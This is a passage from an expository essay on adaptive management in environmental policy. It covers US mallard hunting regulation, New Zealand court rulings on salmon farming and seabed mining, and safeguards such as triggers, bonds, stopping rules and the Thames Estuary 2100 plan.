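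Even where Hirschman is right, his mill is a poor model for most promises of correction. The death of the bamboo threatened the mill's survival, so its managers had a strong reason to be inventive. If the mill had been poisoning villages downstream, it could have gone on making paper, and the villagers, who had the strongest reason to find a solution, would have had no say in running it.

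## How has adaptive management worked in practice?

The managers of Hirschman's paper mill had to improvise when the bamboo died. Adaptive management tries to plan for correction from the start, through cycles of action, monitoring and adjustment. Agencies have promised to work this way for nearly fifty years, so there is evidence of how often they do.

The ecologist C. S. Holling named the method in *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (1978), and Carl Walters gave it a fuller mathematical treatment in *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources* (1986). The idea is older. Williams (2011), in *Adaptive management of natural resources*, finds it in a 1957 book on fisheries, which describes the practice without naming it.

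### How the cycle works

Before the first decision, managers and the people affected agree on measurable objectives and list the actions they are willing to take. Scientists write down rival models of how the system responds to those actions and design monitoring to tell the models apart.

The managers then choose an action, use each model to predict the result, and monitor what happens. They shift weight toward the models that predicted well and use the new weights to choose the next action, which starts the cycle again. Every few years they should also reconsider the objectives and the list of models, which Williams calls double-loop learning.

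The updating step is Bayes's rule:

new weight of a model ∝ old weight × the probability the model gave to what happened.

Suppose one model predicts 7.0 million ducks next spring and another predicts 7.6 million. Because of weather and counting errors, even the right model typically misses by 0.6 million. If the models start with equal weights and the count is 7.1 million, the first model's weight rises to 58 per cent.

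One year therefore settles little. If *d* is the gap between the two predictions and *s* is the typical error, the number of years until the right model has about 95 per cent of the weight is roughly

5.9 × (*s*/*d*)².

This takes about six years with a gap of 0.6 million and 53 years with a gap of 0.2 million. Managers learn quickly only if they take actions that the models strongly disagree about, and only if one of the models is close to the truth.

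### Active management, passive management and trial and error

In active adaptive management, managers choose actions partly for what they will learn. *Adaptive Management and the Future of Environmental Law* (Biber, 2013) gives the example of a forester who doesn't know whether removing dead trees after a fire helps a forest grow back. The forester removes them from five burnt sites, leaves them at five others, and compares the regrowth.

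In passive adaptive management, the forester would take the action with the best predicted result under the best current model at all ten sites, and revise the model if the results differed from its predictions. This is cheaper, but managers can confuse the effects of their actions with those of the environment. Suppose a park bans grazing everywhere, and grass cover rises from 40 to 60 per cent in a wet year. The managers may credit the ban with all 20 points. If they had left half the land grazed and cover there had risen to 55 per cent, they would have known that the ban probably added only about 5 points.

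The timing of interventions makes this mistake more likely. Lee (1999), in *Appraising Adaptive Management*, points out that environmental problems usually attract attention when conditions are extreme, and that milder conditions tend to follow. A manager who changes policy after the worst fishing season in twenty years will probably see an improvement even if the new policy does nothing.

Plain trial and error does not even include a prediction. Williams describes it as "try something, and if it doesn't work try something else". A manager can learn from it that a policy failed, but not why, so the next attempt may be no better informed than the last. Lee still thinks it is more systematic than most public policy, much of which rests on anecdote. Proper experiments cost more and take longer. Lee recommends them where laboratory precision is out of reach but trial and error is too risky.

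### Four theories about ducks

The best-known success is the regulation of duck hunting in the United States. The Fish and Wildlife Service has set the rules by adaptive management since 1995, mainly by tracking the mallard, the most important duck for hunters. The Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024) explains that biologists had long disagreed about whether hunting adds to other deaths or partly replaces them. Suppose 30 of every 100 ducks would die over the winter without hunting, and hunters first shoot 10. If hunting deaths are additive, 30 per cent of the other 90 will still die, leaving 63. If they are fully compensatory, the remaining ducks survive better because they have fewer rivals, and 70 are still alive in spring.

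Biologists also disagreed about how much better mallards breed when there are fewer of them. If crowding strongly limits breeding, a population can replace many of the birds that hunters shoot, so hunters can take more than if the effect is weak. Combining the two disagreements gave four models, which started with equal weights.

The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service reported that by 2003, the models with a weak crowding effect had 91 per cent of the weight, and those with additive hunting deaths had 58 per cent. In 2007, it put the figures at 90 and 60 per cent. According to *Learning and adaptation in the management of waterfowl harvests* (2011), the new weights led to a more cautious hunting policy than in the early years.

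Twelve years of counts had thus given odds of 9 to 1 on the crowding question, but only 3 to 2 on the older and more bitter dispute about hunting deaths. Two biologists who initially put the probability that hunting deaths were additive at 10 and 90 per cent would have moved only to about 14 and 93 per cent. The Service has since replaced the four mallard models with a single model that estimates the strength of both effects from the data.

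### How the Service sets the season

Each year the Service chooses between a closed season and three open ones. In the Mississippi Flyway, one of the country's four migration routes, a restrictive season lasts 30 days, a moderate one 45 and a liberal one 60. A computer calculates the best choice for every combination of the number of mallards and the number of prairie ponds, where many of the ducks breed. The table shows part of the result for 2025, given that the previous season was liberal.

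| Mallards counted | 3 million ponds | 5 million ponds | 7 million ponds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 million | Closed | Closed | Restrictive |
| 4.5 million | Closed | Restrictive | Liberal |
| 5.0 million | Restrictive | Moderate | Liberal |
| 5.5 million | Restrictive | Liberal | Liberal |
| 6.0 million | Liberal | Liberal | Liberal |

In spring 2024 the surveys found 6.61 million mallards and 5.16 million ponds, so the table called for a liberal season.

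Duck hunting suits adaptive management for several reasons. The Service sets the hunting regulations every year, so lessons from one season can improve the next. Pilots and banding crews were already collecting the data, and when the pandemic stopped the surveys in 2020 and 2021, the Service could use model predictions instead. The regulations also give the Service rough control over the harvest. It expects hunters to take about 11 per cent of adult male mallards in a liberal season and 5.5 per cent in a restrictive one. A mistake about the season's length is easy to correct, because the population is large and can breed again in spring.

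The programme is passive. Johnson and Kendall (2002), in *Conditions and limitations on learning in the adaptive management of mallard harvests*, calculated that an active version would do little better, given the models, objectives and options then in use. But passive learning has left some questions open. In the western states, the Service found no relationship between the hunting rules and the share of mallards that hunters shot. Biologists had estimated that share differently in the two periods compared, however, so the change in method may explain the result.

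The evidence about correction has a larger gap. By 2024 the Service had never used its current moderate or restrictive seasons for mid-continent mallards, because every season since 1998 had been liberal, so its forecasts of what the stricter seasons would do rest partly on old data and assumptions. No one has yet seen whether hunters and state governments would accept a closed season if the table prescribed one.

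The councils that represent the states have already asked for fewer closures. In 2003, at their request, the Service ruled out closing the season while there were at least 5.5 million mallards. In 2008 it stopped counting Alaskan birds as part of this population, and its first adjusted threshold was 5.25 million. Simulations suggested that this would make closures 70 per cent more frequent, so the Service settled on 4.75 million, which it calculated would perform as well as the original rule. The adjustment may have been sound, but it shows how agencies can come under pressure to move a limit before it has ever applied.

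The Service does restrict hunting of other ducks. It chose a restrictive season for scaup, a diving duck, in 2024, and its calculations produced a recommendation for another in 2025. So the programme can lead to restrictive seasons, although the mallard rules have not yet required one.

The lag between counting the birds and adjusting the season has also grown. The Service once set each autumn's season after that spring's count, but now sets it before the count. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Waterfowl Population Status Report 2026* (2026) is meant to guide the 2027–28 season, more than a year after the survey. Simulations suggested that deciding earlier would make little difference to results. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Process for Authorizing Seasonal Migratory Game Bird Hunting* (2026) also replaces yearly rulemaking with a memorandum every three years. The Service will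 still review the numbers annually and issue a new memorandum early if the numbers warrant it. Under the old process, it published the final rules an average of seven days before the season opened.

The Service can control hunting well and still have little control over the size of the duck population. Ducks Unlimited's *Waterfowl Season Outlook* reports that scientists blame recent declines mainly on drought and lost wetlands, and that the Service is expected to recommend liberal seasons again for 2027–28. If the scientists are right, a shorter season would do little to reverse the declines.

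The programme's objective has also proved harder to settle than its biology. In *Protocol and practice in the adaptive management of waterfowl harvests*, Johnson and Williams (1999) already thought that unresolved disputes about values were the greatest threat to the programme. The Service had set out to maximise the long-term harvest. According to Johnson and Pine, in *Governing for Learning*, managers later recognised that this was a poor stand-in for what hunters wanted. Hunters cared more about taking part and enjoying the hunt, which managers could not have learned from counting ducks.

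### How rare is the real thing?

Few other programmes have done as well. In *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?* (2007), Walters reviewed more than 100 attempts to use the method, on problems from desert fish to the Great Barrier Reef. Most never ran an experiment, and the few that did had serious trouble with monitoring. He blamed a lack of money for monitoring, officials' unwillingness to admit uncertainty, and a shortage of people willing to lead such projects.

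*Adaptive management of biological systems* (Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer, 2013) reviewed 1,336 articles from a search of the scientific literature and found only 61 that claimed to put the method into practice. These described 54 projects, of which 13 had published monitoring data. The true number of projects is probably higher, since a park manager who adjusts a burning plan has little reason to write a journal article about it. But if a project publishes no data, outsiders can't check whether anyone learned from it.

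The American law professors Robert Fischman and J. B. Ruhl read 53 court decisions on US agencies' adaptive management and found that agencies often practised what the professors call "AM Lite". These agencies promised to monitor and adjust, but left out the parts of the method that would let them learn, such as a clear threshold for changing course. Judges struck down several such plans. Fischman says in *Study cites gap between theory and practice in natural resource management* (2015) that the agencies "all make express promises" to manage adaptively. Plans that reach court are probably worse than average, so the study can't show how common AM Lite is across all agencies.

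Little has changed since. Månsson, Eriksson and colleagues, in *Understanding and overcoming obstacles in adaptive management*, reviewed 65 papers on wildlife and concluded that only a few projects had used the method to get better results. The pink-footed goose in Europe is a promising case. Several countries share population models and hunting quotas, and goose numbers are approaching the agreed target. Johnson and Pine, who have long experience of such programmes, likewise describe the duck programme as a rare example.

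### Three explanations of failure

**Nobody tried adaptive management** in most of Walters's cases, and probably in most AM Lite. Johnson and Pine argue that such failures are predictable because officials have good reasons to avoid the method. An official who sets up an experiment has to admit publicly to not knowing the answer, and may later have to explain why half the sites got the worse treatment. Lee adds that monitoring can reveal whose interests a policy serves. Calling an ordinary plan "adaptive" avoids these risks. Funding is another obstacle, because agencies usually get money to write a plan, but monitoring needs money every year.

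**Some managers tried adaptive management where it did not fit.** Johnson and Pine say managers should first check whether the decision recurs, whether the decision-maker has the legal authority to act, and whether the decision can still change later. They should also check whether people can agree on measurable objectives and a limited list of actions, and whether scientists can build plausible models that monitoring can test. If any answer is no, Johnson and Pine recommend a different method. Regulating duck hunting meets every condition, although agreement on objectives has been shaky. Burying nuclear waste fails the first condition because a country may do it only once, and the results that matter may take thousands of years to appear.

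A problem that once suited adaptive management can also stop suiting it. The method assumes that the system stays stable long enough for people to learn how it works, and Williams warns that a changing climate undermines this assumption. What managers learned about a river a decade ago may no longer be true. Laws can become outdated too. Månsson and colleagues report that legal protection helped the barnacle goose recover so well that it is now Europe's most abundant goose. The same protection prevents managers from setting a target to reduce its numbers, although hunters are still allowed to shoot much rarer species.

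**One careful attempt failed to show whether the action had worked.** Clear examples are hard to find, partly because so few projects get this far, but an attempt to help the humpback chub, an endangered fish in the Grand Canyon, comes close. Between 2003 and 2006, crews removed about 19,000 rainbow trout, which were thought to harm the chub, from one stretch of the Colorado River. The number of young chub rose. But drought had warmed the river in the same years, and trout had also declined elsewhere in the system. Lewis Coggins, Michael Yard and William Pine concluded in *Nonnative Fish Control in the Colorado River in Grand Canyon, Arizona* (2011) that they could not tell which change had helped, so nobody knew whether to keep removing trout.

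The reviews don't settle how the failures divide among these explanations. Månsson and colleagues attribute 73 per cent of the obstacles with empirical support to the management process, 14 per cent to laws and institutions, and 13 per cent to the ecosystem. This is weak evidence that poor execution is mostly to blame, because 11 of their 16 types of obstacle belong to the management process, which would have received 69 per cent if every type had been equally common. They also counted how often papers mentioned an obstacle, not how many projects it ruined.

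### Can the method cope with deep uncertainty?

Johnson and Pine think other approaches suit "deep" uncertainty better than adaptive management does, and by "deep" they mean that "we don't know what we don't know". But deep uncertainty in the wider sense also includes disagreement about which model is right, and adaptive management can help a great deal with that. Opponents can each add a model to the list and use the counts to judge between them. They don't need to agree on the starting weights, because enough good evidence will eventually bring them to agreement, though the dispute about hunting deaths shows that this can take a long time.

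Disagreements about values are harder to resolve because no observation can show that a fishing village matters more than a rare fish. Lee therefore recommends using adaptive management only after the opposing sides have agreed on the questions it should answer, and notes that people have seldom used it this way.

The method is weakest when the true explanation is not among the models being compared. Bayes's rule divides all the weight among those models, so a bad model can end up with nearly all of it because the others are worse. The rule includes no step for detecting this or adding a model, but managers may notice that even their best model predicts badly and start looking for a new one.

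### Does a poor record count against the method?

Defenders reply that people's failure to use adaptive management does not refute the method. Many blame rigid laws and agencies, and Biber describes their proposals to give managers more freedom, for instance by limiting courts' power to review adaptive plans. Biber is wary of rewriting environmental law for this purpose, because flexibility has its own drawbacks and there are many questions that adaptive management cannot answer.

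The reply is largely right as a defence of the method. The duck programme shows that a government agency can run the full cycle for decades and change its policy in response to what it learns. But the reply would be more convincing if defenders said in advance what counts as a proper attempt. Otherwise they can blame every failure on poor execution. If agencies had to answer Johnson and Pine's questions in writing before they started, as the two propose, later reviewers could count how often the method failed among projects that had passed.

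The reply is much weaker when someone offers adaptive management as a reason to take a risky step. Doctors distinguish between how well a drug works when patients take every dose and how well it works in ordinary patients, many of whom stop early. A ministry that promises to manage a new dam adaptively is like an ordinary patient, because it may not follow through. Unless it can show why it will do better than most, the fair starting point for judging its promise is the record of agencies that made the same promise, including those that never carried it out.

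Johnson and Pine also argue that institutions have to act under uncertainty anyway, so they may as well learn from what they do. This is true of duck hunting, where the Service has to set some rule every year, and even a closed season is a decision whose effects it can measure. But nobody has to build the dam, so its promoters have to compare a well-monitored dam with no dam at all, not just with a neglected one.

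## What safeguards make later correction credible?

Judges sometimes have to decide whether a promise of adaptive management is good enough to let a project start. The leading ruling is the Supreme Court of New Zealand's *Sustain Our Sounds Incorporated v The New Zealand King Salmon Company Limited* (2014).

King Salmon applied in 2011 to put nine salmon farms in the Marlborough Sounds, a group of sheltered sea inlets. Salmon feed and waste add nitrogen to the water, and nitrogen feeds algae. The board that heard the application accepted that a shift to murky, nutrient-rich water would be an "ecological disaster", though most of the experts thought it unlikely. Everyone agreed that there were too few measurements of existing water quality. The company had modelled the effects of the amount of feed it wanted to use at first, but not of the larger amounts it hoped to use later. The board still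 approved four farms. Sustain Our Sounds, a campaign group, appealed against all four. A separate case stopped one, and the group lost its appeal against the other three.

The court held that before officials can consider adaptive management, they must have enough evidence to be reasonably sure that it will reduce the uncertainty sufficiently and deal with the risk that remains. It quoted an Australian judge's remark that adaptive management is not a "suck it and see" approach.

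If the plan passes, officials decide whether to let the activity start or forbid it until they know more. They weigh how grave the harm could be, how important the activity is, how much is uncertain, and how far adaptive management would reduce the risk and the uncertainty. The court called this last point vital and used four requirements to judge it:

1. There will be good baseline information about the environment.
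2. The conditions provide for effective monitoring, using appropriate indicators.
3. Thresholds trigger remedies before the damage becomes too serious.
4. People can remedy the effects before they become irreversible.

These requirements correspond closely to the first four premises of the act-and-correct argument. Without a baseline and monitoring, harm may not show, or nobody may recognise it. Thresholds are meant to ensure a response, and the last requirement is about repairing the harm. The wider weighing exercise is relevant to whether acting is better than waiting. The court added that a small remaining risk of wiping out an endangered species might rule out adaptive management, while a larger risk of milder harm might not.

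### What King Salmon had to promise

An independent person had to measure the water for one or two years before the company could build anything. A panel of reviewers would check the results, and the local council had to approve them. The permit would lapse if the council did not approve the measurement plan within three years.

At the Waitata farm, the company could start with 3,000 tonnes of feed a year and increase that by at most 1,000 tonnes at a time, to a maximum of 6,000. It had to spend at least three years at each level before an increase, so reaching the maximum would take at least nine years. If pollution exceeded the standards, the company had to cut the feed or, in serious cases, remove fish until the farm complied.

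This is far more specific than most adaptive management plans, but the court was fairly lenient in applying its own test. The baseline data did not exist yet, but the judges accepted a requirement to collect them before any fish arrived. The board had never explicitly found that the effects could be remedied in time, but the judges treated that finding as implied. When Sustain Our Sounds doubted that the safeguards would work in practice, the court replied that the board made no legal error by relying on people to implement them properly. A plan can therefore pass the test even if nobody has examined whether the council will enforce it.

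### Why the seabed miners lost

The Supreme Court of New Zealand was stricter in *Trans-Tasman Resources Limited v Taranaki-Whanganui Conservation Board* (2021). Trans-Tasman wanted to dig up 50 million tonnes of seabed a year off the North Island, extract the iron ore and put about 90 per cent of the material back. A committee of four had split evenly and approved the mine for 35 years on its chairperson's casting vote. All five judges found the approval unlawful.

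The committee had almost no information about the seabirds and marine mammals in the area. It had told the company to collect that information after getting its permit, and then to write the plans that would define harm. Three of the judges objected that the public could not comment on limits that nobody had yet set.

King Salmon had also been allowed to collect its baseline late, so the two rulings differ on whether that is acceptable. But the salmon board at least had modelling and expert opinion suggesting that a disaster was unlikely. The law on seabed mining also required officials to favour caution when information was inadequate.

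The judges also disagreed with the committee about how to measure repair. The committee had stressed that most effects would stop when the mining stopped, or within a reasonable time afterwards. The majority held that officials must count the whole period of harm. If sea life near the mine took ten years to recover after 35 years of mining, the harm could last 45 years. (Ten years may be optimistic, given how little had returned to parts of the Pacific test track after 44.)

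### Why mining firms turned against adaptive management

In *Murky Waters*, Iorns and Stuart (2017) explain how adaptive management lost its supporters in industry. New Zealand's 2012 law on its outer waters required officials to consider adaptive management before refusing a project because of uncertainty. Companies welcomed this requirement because it gave officials an alternative to refusal.

In 2013, two years after the cargo ship *Rena* spilled oil off New Zealand, Parliament tightened the marine pollution rules and banned adaptive management for projects that discharge harmful substances into the sea. The ban also covered seabed miners, because they discharge sediment, though Parliament apparently gave this little thought. Any condition that looked like adaptive management could now invalidate a permit, so Trans-Tasman, which had offered to monitor the sediment and halt mining if it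 exceeded set limits, argued that these measures were only routine safeguards. Firms probably also have a commercial reason to avoid the adaptive management label, since banks will be slower to finance a mine that regulators can shrink.

The Supreme Court largely accepted Trans-Tasman's argument on this point. It distinguished between a company changing how it works to stay within fixed limits, which is ordinary compliance, and regulators changing the limits as they learn, which is adaptive management. Trans-Tasman's conditions involved only ordinary compliance, but the application still failed because of the missing information.

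Iorns and Stuart gave evidence for a Māori group opposed to the mine, but they criticise the ban. They think it leaves officials to choose between refusing a project and approving it on "dangerously slim and routine conditions".

### Where New Zealand law stands in 2026

Trans-Tasman tried again under a 2024 law that speeds up approvals. Under this law, an expert panel may refuse a project if the harm is out of proportion to the regional or national benefits. The Taranaki Regional Council's *Policy and Planning Committee Agenda* (2025) calls this a very high bar. In its *Taranaki VTM Project Written Comment*, the council urged the panel to assume a plausible worst case wherever the effects were uncertain.

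The panel issued a draft refusal in February 2026. Dawson & Associates, which represented fishing companies that opposed the mine, reports in *TTR Iron Sands Fast Track Application declined* that the panel found no conditions could reliably deal with the risks to the most vulnerable species. Trans-Tasman disagreed with most of the panel's assessments but withdrew its application two weeks later, so there was no final decision (RNZ, *Mining company withdraws application for fast-track approval to mine Taranaki seabed*, 2026).

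A project refused under one law may be approved under a later one. The New Zealand Government's *Open ocean salmon farm Fast-tracked* (2026) announces the approval of a farm that officials had refused in 2023 under an earlier fast-track scheme. The farm should produce almost as much salmon as all the country's existing farms combined.

The King Salmon ruling interpreted the Resource Management Act of 1991, which two new laws are to replace (New Zealand Legislation, *Natural Environment Bill*). Parliament passed the environmental one on 30 September 2026 (Ministry for Cities, Environment, Regions and Transport, *Natural Environment Act 2026*, 2026). The four requirements remain a sensible checklist, but judges will have to decide how much legal force they keep. Seabed miners may not get another chance to test them, because the Labour Party promised before the 2026 election to support a ban,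 according to Kiwis Against Seabed Mining's *Seabed mining ban a step closer as Labour confirms support* (2026).

### Grizzly bears and a promise without a response

The Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, considered a vaguer promise in *Greater Yellowstone Coalition v. Servheen* (2011). In 2007 the Fish and Wildlife Service had removed the grizzly bears around Yellowstone National Park from the list of threatened species. The bears eat the seeds of the whitebark pine, which beetles and disease were killing. In years with few seeds, the bears wander closer to people, and more bears die.

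The Service did not know how losing the pines would affect the bears, but it argued that managers would monitor them and adjust. The judges ruled that "it is not enough to invoke 'adaptive management' as an answer to scientific uncertainty". The plan did not say how much harm from the loss of pines would trigger a response or what that response would be. The bears went back on the list.

In 2013 government biologists concluded that the bears had coped fairly well by eating other things. That doesn't make the ruling wrong, because the Service lacked good grounds for its confidence in 2007. The King Salmon conditions would probably have satisfied the Ninth Circuit better, because they specified a measurement, a limit and a step the company had to take.

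### Triggers with a named response

A trigger strengthens the third premise, that those in charge will respond, because people agree on the response before anybody has jobs or a reputation at stake. The trigger has to specify what someone will measure, what level is too high, who must act, what they must do and how soon.

Officials often set triggers too high because they forget that harm keeps growing during the response. If a harm doubles at a steady rate, the highest safe trigger is

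the most harm people can accept ÷ 2^(response lag ÷ doubling time).

Suppose a lake can tolerate 80 hectares of an invasive weed that doubles its area every two years, and clearing the weed takes four years after the trigger is reached. The trigger must then be no higher than 20 hectares. At that size the weed will look like a minor nuisance, which is when officials will be most tempted to ignore the trigger.

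A trigger can also be so lax that it permits the harm. In 2021 Mexico adopted a sliding scale of responses to illegal fishing in the vaquita's core refuge, where no boats should have been fishing. The strongest measures started only when patrols saw more than 60 boats, even though perhaps ten vaquitas were left and a few nets could have killed them all.

Officials can also change a trigger before it applies, as the managers of the mallard hunt did. It helps if changing the trigger takes longer and needs more signatures than following it.

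### Independent monitoring

Monitoring by outsiders supports the first two premises, that harm will show and that someone will recognise it. But it matters who chooses and pays the outsider. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues describe an experiment with 473 factories there. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke, while checks arranged by the researchers found that 59 per cent did.

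For half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely than the other auditors to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then cut their pollution. Both groups were legally independent of the plants, so a permit that requires only an "independent person" may do little to ensure honest reports.

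Even an honest monitor can miss changes that the permit doesn't require them to look for. For example, monthly nitrogen tests in a bay won't show that the dolphins have left.

### Staged expansion

Growing in stages limits how much damage people can do before they learn of it, which supports the fourth premise, that repair will remove most of the harm. It also gives harm time to show, but only if each stage lasts longer than the harm takes to appear. If extra feed at Waitata took five years to affect the seabed, the first signs of harm from 3,000 tonnes would appear two years after the farm had moved to 4,000.

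The test for moving to the next stage also matters. One of the King Salmon conditions was that seabed pollution must not be statistically significantly worse than in the previous year. If pollution worsened by 5 per cent a year, too little for a yearly survey to distinguish from chance, the farm could pass this test every year for ten years while pollution rose by 63 per cent. The permit also set absolute standards, which should catch such a slow rise if they are strict enough.

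Stages also create supporters, as subsidies do, so stopping is harder at the third stage than at the first.

### Financial bonds

A bond is money that a company hands over, or gets a bank to guarantee, before it starts. The company gets the money back only if it keeps its promise. A bond supports the third premise by making the promise expensive to break, and the fourth by paying for repairs if the company disappears.

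In the Trans-Tasman case, the committee required NZ$500 million of insurance but no bond. The judges ruled that it should have explained why it didn't require one. The insurance covered unplanned events, such as an accident, but would not have paid if the company went bankrupt or left without restoring the site. Justice Glazebrook went further and called it irrational not to require a bond. She noted that once mining ends, the company has no direct economic incentive to keep its promises.

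A bond has to be large enough to make restoration worth the company's while. If restoring a mine costs 50 million dollars and the bond is 10 million, a company that cares only about money will abandon the mine and lose the bond. The bond also has to keep its value if the company fails. American states let large coal companies "self-bond", which meant relying on the company's own financial strength. Three of the biggest went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 with more than 2 billion dollars of self-bonds between them.

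In *A Flexible Assurance Bonding System for Improved Environmental Management* (1990), Robert Costanza and Charles Perrings suggested using bonds to deal with deep uncertainty. A developer would deposit enough to cover the current best estimate of the worst possible damage, and would get money back as evidence showed that the true damage would be smaller. The public and the developer would not need to agree on the odds, and the prospect of a refund would give the developer a reason to pay for research.

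The cost of a bond may be the main obstacle. If a bank charged 2 per cent a year to guarantee a bond of 500 million dollars, the developer would pay 10 million dollars a year even if nothing went wrong. People would also disagree about how bad the worst case could be, and a bond cannot reverse some harms, such as the extinction of a species.

### Expiry dates

Most permits and laws continue until somebody ends them, so people who want a correction have to win support for it. An expiry date shifts that burden to those who want the policy to continue. This helps with the third premise, especially where harmful policies survive because nobody is paying attention, as Freitas-Groff found with American state laws.

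The US Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons in 1994 for ten years, and let the ban expire in 2004. Congress also put expiry dates on 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent, and it repeatedly extended the others until they lapsed in 2020. Expiry dates can therefore end a policy, but legislators can also renew one as a formality.

An expiry date does not ensure the right decision. Good policies can lapse because a legislature is deadlocked. A licence that expires after 30 years gives no protection against harm in year three. An expiry date works best if the evidence is due shortly before it and the holder must show that the policy is safe.

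### Stopping rules in clinical trials

Medical researchers have the most precise safeguards of this kind. Before the first patient enrols, the researchers write the rule for stopping the trial into its plan. While the trial is running, a committee of outside experts reviews the results, which the trial's doctors usually cannot see. These safeguards support the second and third premises.

Testing a treatment repeatedly during a trial raises the risk of a false alarm. If the treatment has no effect and researchers test it once at the usual 5 per cent level, that risk is 5 per cent. If they test it five times as the data build up, the risk rises to about 14 per cent. In 1979, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a widely used solution that requires very strong evidence early and less later. With five tests, the first result must be so extreme that chance would produce it only about once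 in 200,000 trials. The threshold for the last test is about 4 per cent, and the overall risk of a false alarm stays at 5 per cent.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested drugs that doctors were already giving to people with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. The drugs made the heartbeat more regular, and few people expected them to do harm. The trial's monitoring board still asked for a threshold for stopping early because of harm, as well as one for benefit. The researchers stopped two of the drugs in 1989, after patients had spent an average of ten months in the trial. By then, 56 of the 730 patients taking one of those two drugs had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo.

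The rule worked because deaths came quickly and were easy to count, and because there was a comparison group. A similar rule in a trial of DES would have missed the daughters' cancers. Stopping early can also exaggerate a treatment's benefit, because a trial is most likely to cross the boundary when chance has made the treatment look better than it is. Committees may also overrule the boundary, and sometimes should, for instance if a drug causes slightly more headaches but saves lives.

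### Planning the next step before it is needed

A trigger for one harm is fairly simple, but flood planners need a sequence of steps, some of which take decades to complete, without knowing how fast the sea will rise. Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues developed a method for such problems in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (2013).

Planners start by listing possible actions, such as raising a wall or building a barrier. For each one, they work out what conditions would make it stop working, then estimate when those conditions might arrive if the sea rises slowly or quickly. The resulting map shows when each action would stop working and which others planners could switch to before then. They choose first steps that keep good alternatives open, and watch for signs that it is time to switch.

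The time needed to build the next step determines when to decide on it. If a city's wall will fail when the sea has risen by 60 centimetres, and a replacement takes 30 years to plan and build, the city would have to decide at least 30 years before the sea reaches that level.

| Rise per year | Wall fails after | Latest time to decide | Sea-level rise at that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 mm | 150 years | Year 120 | 48 cm |
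| 8 mm | 75 years | Year 45 | 36 cm |
| 15 mm | 40 years | Year 10 | 15 cm |

A city that expects a slow rise might set its trigger at 48 centimetres. If the sea instead rises 15 millimetres a year, the wall will fail eight years after the trigger, 22 years before the replacement is ready. A trigger of 15 centimetres would be safe at all three rates, but if the rise is slow, the city will start work more than 80 years early. Planners who disagree about future sea levels can avoid both mistakes by agreeing on a rule that uses the measured rate as well as the level. They would still need a margin in case the rise speeds up during construction.

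### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

The best-known plan of this kind protects London and the Thames estuary, where about 1.4 million people live at risk of tidal flooding. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published the plan in 2012. The main defences are walls along the river and the Thames Barrier, a row of gates that close against very high tides. Britain took almost 30 years after the North Sea flood of 1953 to get the Barrier working.

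The planners expected the sea to rise by about 90 centimetres by 2100, but made sure their sequence of options could cope with a rise of up to 2.7 metres in extreme water levels. They planned to maintain the existing system first, then raise the walls, and later improve or replace the Barrier, rather than build for the worst case immediately. In the meantime, councils should keep land free for the later steps.

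The Agency tracks ten indicators, including sea level, peak river flow, the condition of the walls, how often the Barrier closes, and how much people build on the flood plain. It reviews the indicators every five years and the whole plan every ten.

Indicators need interpretation. Operators closed the Thames Barrier 50 times in the winter of 2013–14, far more than in any earlier season, mostly to hold back the tide and make room for floodwater coming down the river after heavy rain. Someone who looked only at the total might have concluded that the sea was rising much faster than expected.

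In its 2023 revision, the Agency gave landowners and public bodies until 2050 to raise the walls upstream of the Barrier, 15 years earlier than in the original plan. Higher walls let operators leave the gates open on more high tides, which reduces wear on the machinery and leaves more time for maintenance. The government is to choose the Barrier's successor by 2040 so that it can be working by 2070. That allows 30 years, about as long as the first Barrier took.

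The revision shows that an agency can keep measuring for a decade and then move a deadline forward, which is more than most adaptive management programmes have achieved. But so far the agency has mainly corrected a timetable. Private owners will have to pay to raise many of the walls, and a future government will have to fund a new barrier. The plan helps most with the first two premises and gives people enough time for the third.

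### Do fixed triggers defeat the purpose?

Critics object that fixed triggers take away the flexibility that makes adaptation worthwhile. People choose a trigger when they know least, and ten years later they may have learned that it measures the wrong thing or that the prescribed response makes matters worse. A rule that called for a new barrier after a set number of closures could have been triggered in 2014 because of rain. Companies may also learn to satisfy the measurement without reducing the harm, for example by moving fish cages away from the sampling points.

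Whether discretion is better depends on how often officials misuse it. Suppose a trigger goes off ten times, eight times for a real danger and twice by mistake. Ignoring a real danger loses 100, and responding to a false one loses 20. Always obeying the trigger therefore loses 40 in total. If officials can use their judgment and correctly dismiss both false alarms, they do better only if they ignore fewer than one in 20 real dangers. If a needless response loses 200, they can ignore almost half of the real dangers and still do better. Fixed triggers therefore suit cases where a needless response is a small loss, such as a season without fishing, better than cases where it means building a barrier.

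For expensive responses, the trigger can start preparations instead of construction. Drawing up designs and buying land can be done for a small part of the final cost, and shortens the lag if the danger proves real.

Fixing the limits and leaving the methods open removes much of the remaining conflict, as the Supreme Court's distinction in the Trans-Tasman case suggests. A salmon farmer may change the feed, move the cages or keep fewer fish, provided the water stays within the standard. Where the limit may be wrong, the rule can require officials to act by default but let an independent panel suspend the response for a fixed time if it publishes its reasons. Officials could tighten a limit at once but loosen it only after such a review. If the original limit was far too strict, a company would find this unfair and would have to bear the cost until the panel agreed to loosen it.

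## What if the decisive effects are unforeseen?

Triggers, bonds and stopping rules depend on people knowing roughly what to look for. A panel can tighten the limit on nitrogen in a bay only because somebody suspected that nitrogen might do harm. The doctors who prescribed DES to pregnant women checked whether the pregnancies lasted, but nobody tracked the health of the daughters born from them.

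Unawareness means not having thought of some of an action's possible consequences. A roulette player doesn't know where the ball will land, but can list all 37 slots. An unaware person has an incomplete list and can't say what is missing. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø give the discoveries of HIV and the structure of DNA as examples of things that people could not have imagined, or had no words to describe, beforehand.

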